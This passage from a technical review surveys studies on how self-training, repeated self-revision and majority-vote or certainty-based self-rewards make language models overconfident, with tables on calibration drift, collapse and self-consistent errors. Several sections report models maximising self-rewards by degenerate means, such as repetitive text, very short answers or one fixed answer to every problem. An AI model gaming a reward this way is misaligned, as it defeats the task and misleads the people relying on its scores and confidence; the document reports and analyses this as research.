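The starting model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. Any change that lowered it would also have looked like better calibration, even if the confidence became no more useful. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model first. They fitted a temperature (about 10.5 on average) on half of the questions, kept it fixed through the later rounds, and recorded how far average confidence exceeded accuracy on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. They call this quantity drift, which is positive when the model is overconfident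 and negative when it is underconfident.

Five rounds of self-training moved accuracy from 0.573 to 0.567. AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise. Drift reached +0.049, so a model that was calibrated at the start ended with average confidence of about 62% and accuracy of about 57%.

The model's most confident answers became less accurate, which is more worrying for a user. Accuracy in the most confident fifth fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or from 104 right answers out of 120 to an average of 96. Average precision, a measure of ranking that gives most weight to the top of the list, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the fall was larger than sampling error in all three runs. This decline barely affected AUROC because AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally. A user who checks only the doubtful answers would have accepted eight more errors out of 120.

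The model's entropy on the answers it generated for training fell 60% between the first round and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117. Training on truncated answers also strengthened the effect of truncation in later rounds. The share of tokens so probable that the sampler had only one option rose from 73% to 90%, and the share of the model's entropy that the sampler kept fell from 81% to 64%.

### Changing one part of the loop at a time

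Sumit and colleagues then varied the loop. In the table, "entropy kept" is the average share of entropy on generated answers that is kept from one round to the next, and 1 means no sharpening. The last column gives accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers, where they report it.

| Training | Runs | Entropy kept | Drift | AUROC | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 0.711 | 0.867 |
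| Standard loop | 3 | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Exact sampling | 1 | 0.856 | +0.026 | 0.705 | – |
| Half the answers, two passes | 3 | 0.881 | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
| One pass | 3 | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 | −0.073 | 0.703 | – |
| Two exact samples per question | 3 | 0.902 | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Focal loss | 3 | 0.969 | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
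| 50% reference answers | 3 | 1.313 | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |
| Most confident half only | 1 | 0.830 | +0.046 | 0.725 | – |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% in all of them, so none of the changes made the model much better or noticeably worse at answering the exam questions.

Turning off truncation slowed the sharpening, and training for one pass slowed it more. With both changes, entropy stayed flat throughout, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. This is the best evidence that the sharpening comes from how developers usually run self-training. The result is from a single run, but it closely matched a specific prediction.

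One pass is also half as much training as two, which could by itself explain the difference. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained on a random half of the answers for two passes, which takes the same number of steps as one pass over all of them. Entropy fell faster with two passes over half the answers, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training. But confidence on the exam questions didn't grow in either case, with a drift of −0.003 for the two-pass run and −0.017 for the one-pass run. A developer who only wants to stop overconfidence from growing might therefore do as well by training less as by avoiding repetition.

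The run in which the model's entropy on its own answers stayed flat still drifted, ending at −0.073, which is underconfident. The zero-gradient argument applies to the distribution the training answers came from. It doesn't cover the model's confidence on a different task, such as picking a letter in an exam. Watching entropy during training is therefore a poor substitute for testing calibration.

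Sumit and colleagues suggest that two effects compete. Training on tokens that already have a high probability sharpens the model, while giving more weight to less certain tokens softens it. Drawing two exact samples per question softens the model because the two answers sometimes disagree, and training then pushes it towards both. In a single run with four exact samples per question, the drift went further, to −0.129. Khan and Misri saw a similar effect when contradictory labels held down their model's confidence.

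The focal loss causes a similar shift by giving less weight to tokens the model is confident about. It multiplies each token's ordinary loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token and γ is a number the developer sets. With γ = 2, a token given 50% probability keeps a quarter of its loss, and one given 90% keeps a hundredth. In the experiment, the focal loss raised AUROC to 0.742 and the accuracy of the most confident fifth to 0.908, better than at the start. But it also pushed average confidence about 13 points below accuracy.

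That is mostly a temperature error. A single rescaling, which needs no labels, brought the focal-loss model's calibration error back to about the level of the standard loop and preserved its better ranking. Temperature and ranking responded to different changes. One pass over the answers kept the temperature near its starting value but did not clearly improve the ranking, while the focal loss and the paired samples improved the ranking but moved the temperature too far.

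The largest temperature drift, −0.190, came from replacing half of each round's answers with the datasets' reference answers, a common defence against model collapse. This lowered the overconfident starting model's raw ECE by 0.072, but the calibrated measure shows that it made the model strongly underconfident on other questions, even though the added answers were correct. Average precision stayed near its starting value, and AUROC didn't rise by more than chance could explain.

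Keeping only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident did not stop the drift. It ended at +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half with the same amount of training. This is expected from the two-option example, since the filter removes the unlikely answers that hold confidence down. However, Sumit and colleagues tried only one selection rule in one run, and they call the result a warning.

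All these effects are small. The drifts range from about 0.02 to 0.2, and the differences in AUROC from 0.02 to 0.04. The main comparisons rest on three runs each, with no correction for the number of comparisons. That is too few runs to establish that the focal loss ranked answers better than training on half the data (0.742 against 0.721). The study tested the remedies on only one small model and one set of questions, and measured the model's confidence only from option letters. It used an 8-billion-parameter model only in the part about temperature.

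Another of the study's initial hypotheses was that calibration gets worse at an earlier round than accuracy. One of the three runs supported it and the other two were inconclusive, but accuracy never declined enough in any run to test it properly. Five rounds on short factual answers may be too few to show what a longer loop would do, and the study doesn't show how confidence behaves when training improves the model.

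### Text that the model finds too easy

The idea of giving confident tokens less weight comes from work on model collapse. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, gave clearly higher probabilities to text it had generated itself than to text it hadn't seen before. The original model gave both kinds of text similar probabilities.

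A model that matched human writing perfectly and sampled exactly from its own distribution would show no such gap, because its output would have the same statistics as human text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect fitting and to sampling methods that favour probable tokens. The gap means that generated text contains an unusually large share of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and more training on these tokens would raise their probability further. The finding doesn't strictly measure overconfidence, since there were no right or wrong answers.

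Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, removes such tokens from the loss:

loss for a token = −log *p* if *p* ≤ γ, and 0 if *p* > γ

Here γ is a threshold, set to 0.9 in their main experiments. A token to which the model gives a probability of 60% adds the usual 0.51 to the loss, and a token at 95% adds nothing. In the two-option example, if A has a probability of 95%, training ignores the samples that are A, while the 5% that are B still push A's probability down at full strength. This lowers the model's confidence, which can offset the effect of truncated sampling. In a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

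To test the loss on language models, the researchers trained models in six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote all of the earlier training text, and the researchers added the same amount of new human writing, so the human share fell from all of the text to about a sixth. They then gave the model pairs of continuations, one factually right and one wrong, and counted how often it gave the right one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. They counted a model as failed when its score on the first slice of text, which models had rewritten most often, fell below 75%.

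Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues say that truncated cross-entropy lets a model tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. This figure is a ratio of times to failure for LLaMA-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text. The score crossed 75% between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and at about the third with the truncated loss. But in their conclusion they give a factor of 1.7, which is also the result of interpolating between the scores at each stage.

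The gain also varied considerably. On a second collection of text, which mixed Wikipedia with common-sense and arithmetic problems, the same model's score fell below 75% at the first rewriting with either loss. A second small model, Gemma-3-1b, did better with the truncated loss on both collections, by factors of about 3.4 and 1.8 using the same kind of interpolation. These ratios depend heavily on the chosen threshold. By the last stage on Wikipedia text, LLaMA's score on the first slice was 64.3% with the ordinary loss and 68.2% with the truncated loss, so truncation slowed the decline but did not stop it.

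Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues evaluated their method, truncated cross-entropy, by how much knowledge the models retained, and did not check whether confidence matched accuracy. Sumit and colleagues checked this in their own training loop. The final drift was −0.019 with truncated cross-entropy and +0.049 with the standard loss, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers was 0.831 instead of 0.800. The AUROC of 0.714 was not clearly better than before. The method held temperature steady about as well as training for a single pass, which is simpler and takes half the computation.

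### Repeated revision without repeated training

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues report a much larger rise in overconfidence. They tested two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The second is a Llama model trained to reason at length. Each model answered a question, wrote feedback on its own answer, and answered again with the question, the earlier answer and the feedback in its prompt. It then repeated the cycle.

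Most of these experiments involved no training, so the model's parameters stayed the same and only its input text changed between rounds. In the basic version the model answered directly, and in the chain-of-thought version it first wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning.

In the remaining experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model before the revisions started. The training data followed a method from *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), in which small models critique their own wrong answers using the correct solutions as a guide. The researchers filtered the critiques before training on them. Because the data already included outside information, these experiments don't test what happens when a model trains on its own unchecked answers.

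With basic prompting, Llama-2's accuracy fell as the revisions went on, and its ECE rose to the highest level of any Llama-2 version, though not above 0.7. By the fifth round, its high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. The DeepSeek model's ECE started much higher than Llama-2's and stayed high throughout. With basic prompting, its accuracy dipped and then improved, but its high-confidence answers also became less reliable. Sumit and colleagues similarly found the worst damage among the answers that a user would be most inclined to trust.

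Expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise in every case. Chain-of-thought prompting gave both models their best accuracy and tended to give a lower ECE, particularly for Llama-2. Fine-tuning improved Llama-2's accuracy and ECE compared with basic prompting alone. The same fine-tuning left the DeepSeek model with the lowest accuracy of all its versions and one of the highest calibration errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tuning data suited it badly. They also found that recalibrating at different points in the cycle gave different results.

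An ECE approaching 0.7 can't be compared directly with a drift of 0.049, because Huang and colleagues report raw ECE, which includes any miscalibration a model had before the first revision. Sumit and colleagues' model had a raw ECE of 0.391 before any self-training, and five rounds added only 0.015. Raw ECE also rises when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, which may be part of what happened with Llama-2. If an ECE of 0.7 comes entirely from overconfidence, at most 30% of the answers can be right, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

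The loops also differ in what can raise confidence. When a model revises an answer, its prompt contains the earlier answer and its own comments, which can make it more likely to choose the same answer again even though its parameters haven't changed. Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers showed how strong such an effect can be. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, the exam questions came without any earlier answers, so a rise in confidence had to come from changes in the parameters.

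Neither group ran both loops on the same model with the same measure, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from revision and how much from the way of measuring. The drift of 0.049 is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to retrain a model on its own answers, although it comes from a small study. Huang and colleagues' results matter more to someone who lets a finished model revise its answers several times and then relies on its final reported confidence.

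## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When a model trains on exact samples of its own answers, the rare answers keep its confidence from rising on average. A majority-vote reward goes only to the most common answer, so the rare ones no longer offset it, and each round of training makes that answer more likely to win the next vote.

### From pseudo-labels to votes

The idea is older than language models. Researchers training classifiers often had few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and they assumed a good boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. Making a classifier more confident on unlabelled examples moves its boundary away from them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* names two early methods. Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimisation, from 2004, rewards low-entropy predictions on the unlabelled examples, and Lee's pseudo-labelling,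 from 2013, treats the classifier's confident predictions as correct.

Both methods reinforce mistakes as readily as correct predictions. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, the pseudo-label is "dog", and training on it makes the classifier more likely to predict "dog" next time. This is usually called confirmation bias, as in Arazo and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

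Developers of language models first used votes to build a fixed training set. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept those that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for one or a few rounds. In 2025, several groups used the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, taking a new vote among the model's latest answers at every step. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. At about the same time, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied almost the same reward to ordinary training sets. Other groups dropped the vote and rewarded certainty directly, measured by the entropy or the probability of each response.

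### What the vote does to one question

Reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the model. For a single question, training looks for the distribution of responses that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the current distribution)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the developer sets β. The solution multiplies the current probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under a majority vote, the winning answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. If the winning answer has probability *p*, its odds therefore change as follows:

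*p*/(1 − *p*) → e^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. An answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67, which the first round raises to 1.81, or a probability of 64%. Three more rounds raise it to 83%, 93% and 97%. The rule doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the 40% answer is wrong and the right one started at 30%, the right one falls to 18%, 8%, 3% and 1% over the same four rounds.

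The compounding depends on measuring the distance from the latest model in every round, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* does in this derivation. If the penalty always measured distance from the starting model, the answer's probability would rise to 64% and stay there. In practice, keeping the starting model as the reference offers little protection because developers tend to choose a small β. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000, so the optimum is practically 100% with either reference model.

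In the compounding version, the winning answer's probability provably converges to 100% if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update raises its probability. Near 100%, each full step divides the other answers' combined probability by about e^(1/β). Actual training takes only a small step toward the optimum each round, so 64% is an upper limit for the first round, and convergence can only be slower than the formula suggests.

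If the model draws many samples and has a clear favourite, the same answer is likely to keep winning. With few samples or a close contest, a different answer can win. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time, the other still wins a majority vote among three samples 35% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the votes on individual problems. Among the problems on which a small Llama model ended up worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training. So in a close contest, the reward can amplify whichever answer happens to win early.

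Sharpening can also improve accuracy, which explains its appeal. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 70 of them, and on the other 30 the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. If agreement is used as the measure of confidence, the model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is 70% and 70% of its most common answers are right. A single sample is right only 55% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2).

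After complete sharpening, every sample is the majority answer. Single-sample accuracy, which most benchmarks measure, rises from 55% to 70%. Agreement rises to 100%, so a model that was calibrated before sharpening is now 30 points overconfident.

### Early gains and later collapse

Real training runs show such gains. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With each collection, the self-rewarded model's best score was about double the starting model's. With two of them, it roughly matched the score from training on the true answers.

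The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. The self-rewarded model at first improved on these as fast as one trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final performance, then got much worse while the other model kept improving. The self-reward jumped suddenly as performance collapsed. The researchers read the model's responses and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

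A model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer maximizes this reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its samples all agree, so each earns the full reward, and its confidence, measured by agreement, is 100% even though hardly any of its answers are right.

Their proposed remedy scores the reasoning as well as the final answer, favouring responses whose intermediate steps already make that answer more probable than the alternatives. Trained with this reward, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. But the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer with consistent reasoning can also earn it.

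*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems. Early on, training on the voted answers matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the self-reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

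They also compared five rewards that need no correct answers, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Very short answers |
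| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy across tokens | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Five tokens at 90% each give 0.59, while 50 tokens at 98% each give 0.36. A reward based on this probability therefore favours the short response, even though the model gives each of its tokens a lower probability. The entropy rewards use averages, which a model can improve by repeating a predictable phrase. All of these rewards can make a model more confident without helping it solve the problem. Performance held up longest with voting and self-certainty, but eventually declined with them too.

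To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with 100 passes over each and trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. These runs used a different reward from the vote, but the results match the pattern predicted by the odds formula.

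### The starting model

How long a model can train on its own rewards before it collapses depends heavily on what it learned beforehand. By step 200, Qwen2.5-1.5B's self-rewards had almost stopped matching the true answers. In a related model trained further on worked reasoning, they matched more than 80% of the time throughout. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes using this difference to choose a model before an expensive training run. A developer would briefly train each candidate on its own votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its self-rewards match the true rewards.

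Among seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from training on true answers. In a fast version of the test, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test processed 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training would have. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but they record how often the self-reward matches the reward from the correct answer, which requires having the correct answers.

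Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about starting models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* With self-generated rewards, Qwen models improved in mathematics and science, which their original training covered well, but not on graph puzzles, which it probably covered poorly. Llama models failed in all three areas. A small Llama model succeeded after more training on mathematical text and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Self-generated rewards seem to work best where a model has already learned a lot from outside data.

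### Why many questions can end with one answer

Surprisingly, collapse was also more likely with more training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* used majority votes as the reward on random subsets of the DAPO dataset, with 600 training steps each time. Training collapsed on subsets of 512 or more problems but not on those of 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions.

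The odds formula can't explain this. It describes the model's answers to each question moving towards that question's own majority answer, and nothing in it pulls different questions towards the same answer. The researchers suggest that with few problems the model learns isolated answers without changing much overall, and they found that its output distribution moved about twice as far with 512 problems as with 32. Another reason, according to Shafayat and colleagues, is that the samples soon become unanimous on a small set. Their training method rewards a response only for doing better than the average for its question, so the model has nothing left to learn from once every sample agrees.

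A mathematical account of the effect comes from Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. It starts with a single question that has two possible answers, A and B, and three samples per vote. Let *p* be the probability of A. All three samples are A with probability *p*³, and training then pushes the raw score for A up in proportion to 1 − *p*. All three are B with probability (1 − *p*)³, and training pushes the score down in proportion to *p*. The two kinds of split vote cancel each other on average, which leaves

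average push = *p*³(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)³*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Training raises the probability of answer A when it is above 50% and lowers it when it is below, so without influence from other questions, the more likely answer becomes even more likely.

Questions aren't on their own in a language model, because they share parameters. Some changes to those parameters move every answer the same way, such as a growing preference for one number or format. Ding represents this by splitting the raw score for question *i* into two parts:

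score = *uᵢ* + λ*v*

Here *uᵢ* belongs to that question, all questions share *v*, and λ is the strength of the sharing.

Suppose one question is at 60% for A and another is at 40%. Their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so *v* doesn't move. If chance then moves *v* slightly towards A, taking the questions to 65% and 45%, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.024, and *v* moves further towards A. If this continues, the second question will also pass 50% for A.

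The same nudge has the opposite effect on confident answers. Questions at 90% and 10% move to 92% and 12%, where the pushes are +0.063 and −0.081, so *v* moves back. Questions that favour different answers amplify a shared nudge when confidence is below 79% and damp it when confidence is higher.

The outcome therefore depends on a race. With *N* questions, each question's own parameter gets only 1/*N* of the training, so it takes longer to become confident enough to be safe. The shared parameter gets a push from every question, and a nudge to it grows at a rate that does not depend on *N*. More questions give the nudge more time to grow. The critical number of questions is roughly

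*N* = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × ln(*F*\*/*F*))

where δ is the size of the initial nudge, *F* is the push at the starting level of confidence, and *F*\* is the largest possible push, 0.096, which occurs at 79%. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter, and a more confident starting model can train on more questions safely.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the self-reward reached 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two options. The critical number is close to the 512 problems in the language-model experiment only by coincidence, because λ was a free choice. When every question started above the 79% line, no answers changed in any run.

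Ding then tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks had to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. They learned from labelled examples until they were 82% to 92% accurate, and then trained on votes alone in 924 runs.

The strongest result came from a design that removed the shared direction. It ran the digits through the network in both orders and subtracted the results, which cancelled any shift common to all questions. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back an adjustable shared bias, 335 of 336 runs at the two highest settings collapsed. In an ordinary network, collapse also became more common with more questions. One network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 questions and in all six with 512 or more.

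The numerical predictions did worse. Ding estimated each run's probability of collapse from measurements of the starting network. The estimates ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but they averaged 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. As yes-or-no forecasts, they were right in 71% of cases, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. One network predicted to be almost immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions failed partly because the strength of the sharing changes during training.

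A reward for keeping the two answers balanced across questions stopped the network from giving the same answer every time. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on a different arbitrary pattern and became confident in that. A developer who checks only for identical answers could miss this kind of collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The same race plausibly sets the limit of a few hundred problems in those models, but this is still a conjecture.

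### Training on the test questions

Test-time training is the most promising use of self-rewards because small question sets seem safe. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of a 2023 mathematics competition, without their answers. The model's accuracy rose and stayed up on those problems and on a second competition. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of another competition. But the gains were modest compared with taking a majority vote among the untrained model's answers. Majority voting therefore provides much of the benefit of test-time training without any training, though it requires more samples per question.

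Average scores can also hide worse answers to individual questions. Lin and colleagues sorted problems by how test-time training changed three models' answers. Across two benchmarks, the models kept solving 44.5% of the problems, got worse on 21.6%, and started solving only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. The damage depended strongly on the model. On 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8%, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%.

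Llama's average accuracy on those 500 problems still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so gains on other problems must have outweighed the losses. But on a particular question, the model may now give the same wrong answer every time when it used to give the right one fairly often. Resampling would then no longer reveal any uncertainty.

Lin and colleagues propose tracking how often a problem's winning answer changes from one step to the next, a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This rate rises while no answer dominates and falls once one does, before test accuracy visibly drops. Their method reduces the reward while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to answers with substantial minority support, and often skips problems that were once contested but have since settled. For Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Without an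 outside check, however, nobody can tell which problems make up the remaining 28%.

### How wrong votes can still help

Training on wrong answers doesn't always make a model worse at other questions. In one experiment, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, and the model was increasingly giving the same wrong answer each time it tried a problem. Its accuracy on two separate competitions still improved.

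*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains such results by looking at whole batches of questions. Each training step adds up the gradients from many questions and updates the shared parameters once. With batches of typical size, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong vote has little effect on that answer. The overall effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors point in the same direction or cancel out.

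If someone flips each correct reward at random with probability ε, the average update becomes

(1 − 2ε) × the update from true answers

Flipping 30% of the rewards thus shortens the step to 40% of its length but doesn't change its direction. Flipping rewards by a shared rule does far more damage. The researchers flipped 20% of the rewards by response length, so that the longest correct responses lost their reward and the shortest incorrect ones gained one. The cosine between the resulting update and the true one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, fell to 0.29. With 31% of the rewards flipped, it fell below zero.

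Majority votes behaved like random flips. On all five models tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. Training on votes also corrected answers to problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It became wrong on 4.4% of the problems where it had been correct. This result is much more encouraging than the count by Lin and colleagues, which covered the problems the models trained on.

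The match holds for single steps, but small differences add up. On 500 competition problems, 20 steps of training on true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to only 77.2%. When the model trained on votes, its votes on the training problems became steadily more concentrated from step 8 to step 20, but the majority answers did not become more accurate. Over the whole run, the gap between the share of samples that agreed with the vote and the share that were right grew from 9 to 15 points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points when the model trained on true answers. Overconfidence can therefore grow well before any collapse, while the updates still point in a useful direction.

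These results are compatible with Ding's theory, in which a shared error starts small and needs time to grow. The errors in successive steps leaned slightly in the same direction and built up a little faster than expected by chance. But 20 steps is far fewer than the hundreds after which other runs collapsed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also predicts trouble when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate, yet the model that trained on 32 problems went over them 600 times without collapsing. Neither account yet explains all the evidence.

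### Selecting questions by confidence

If uncertain questions cause the collapse, a developer could leave them out. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's samples agreed most, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The model then trained for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on the whole collection with correct answers. Ding's theory predicts this protection because an update shared across questions has less effect on those the model already answers confidently. It also predicts that the protection can eventually fail. In a simulation where the model started with 88% confidence on 70% of the questions and 57% on the rest, collapse still occurred with about 14,700 questions.

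A method can prevent collapse and still leave a model overconfident. A filter based on agreement keeps questions that the model confidently gets wrong, and rewarding the majority answer then makes the model more confident in its mistakes. Lin and colleagues instead slightly reduce the reward when one answer has dominated from the start. They reason that an answer that has never had competition may be a mistake the model cannot escape. Both approaches improved test scores, so the scores alone don't show which is the better way to treat questions the model answers confidently.

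Selecting answers by confidence looks less promising than selecting questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a vote decided by self-certainty gave the wrong reward to 23.3% of responses, compared with 7.5% for a plain majority vote. The self-certainty vote's errors also tended more in the same direction, because it favours confident responses on every question. In the self-training experiments by Sumit and colleagues, keeping only the most confident half of the answers did not stop confidence from drifting upward.

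Another option is to take the votes once, from the starting model, and keep them fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and worked about as well as voting again at every step. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that fixed votes, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, supplied far less of the update that true answers would give. Some of the stability may therefore come from weaker training.

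Stopping training early was the most dependable way to avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. Early stopping protects accuracy, but the model's answers grow more uniform from the start of training, so it may already be overconfident when its accuracy peaks.

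## Why a model's check of its own answers misses its errors

Shafayat and colleagues needed about 170 problems with known correct answers to decide when to stop training. A developer without such problems might have the model check itself, by asking it the same question again or asking whether its answer is right. Both checks use the same parameters that produced the answer, so whatever caused a mistake can also keep the check from catching it.

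### Ten samples and ten witnesses

Suppose ten people saw a car that was either red or blue. Each names the right colour 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both colours were equally likely beforehand and all ten people say red, the odds that the car was red are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to one. Suppose instead that a model answers 70 of 100 such questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question. Ten samples from the model on any question will always agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time, as often as a single sample.

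Most models fall between these extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* samples are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, ten samples count as 2.7 independent votes, and no number of samples can count as more than 3.3. The study concludes that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy doesn't work as a way to lower the correlation.

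Separate samples agree without influencing one another because they all come from the same distribution. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, about eight in ten samples will contain it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They put each question to five open models in four runs of 32 samples, used three of the runs to estimate how often each model gives each answer, and simulated independent answers at those rates. The simulated answers agreed about as much as the real ones in the fourth run, for every model and on both question sets. Drawing more samples therefore gives a more precise estimate of how often a model gives an answer, but does not show whether that answer is true.

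In older data from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the same simulation accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The rest may have arisen because different people ran the model with different prompts.

Those data come from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate, although its samples agreed less (82% on average, against 89%). Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and question set, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to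 0.59.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that resampling can't reveal. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

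They then measured how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B on science questions.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
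| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.87 |

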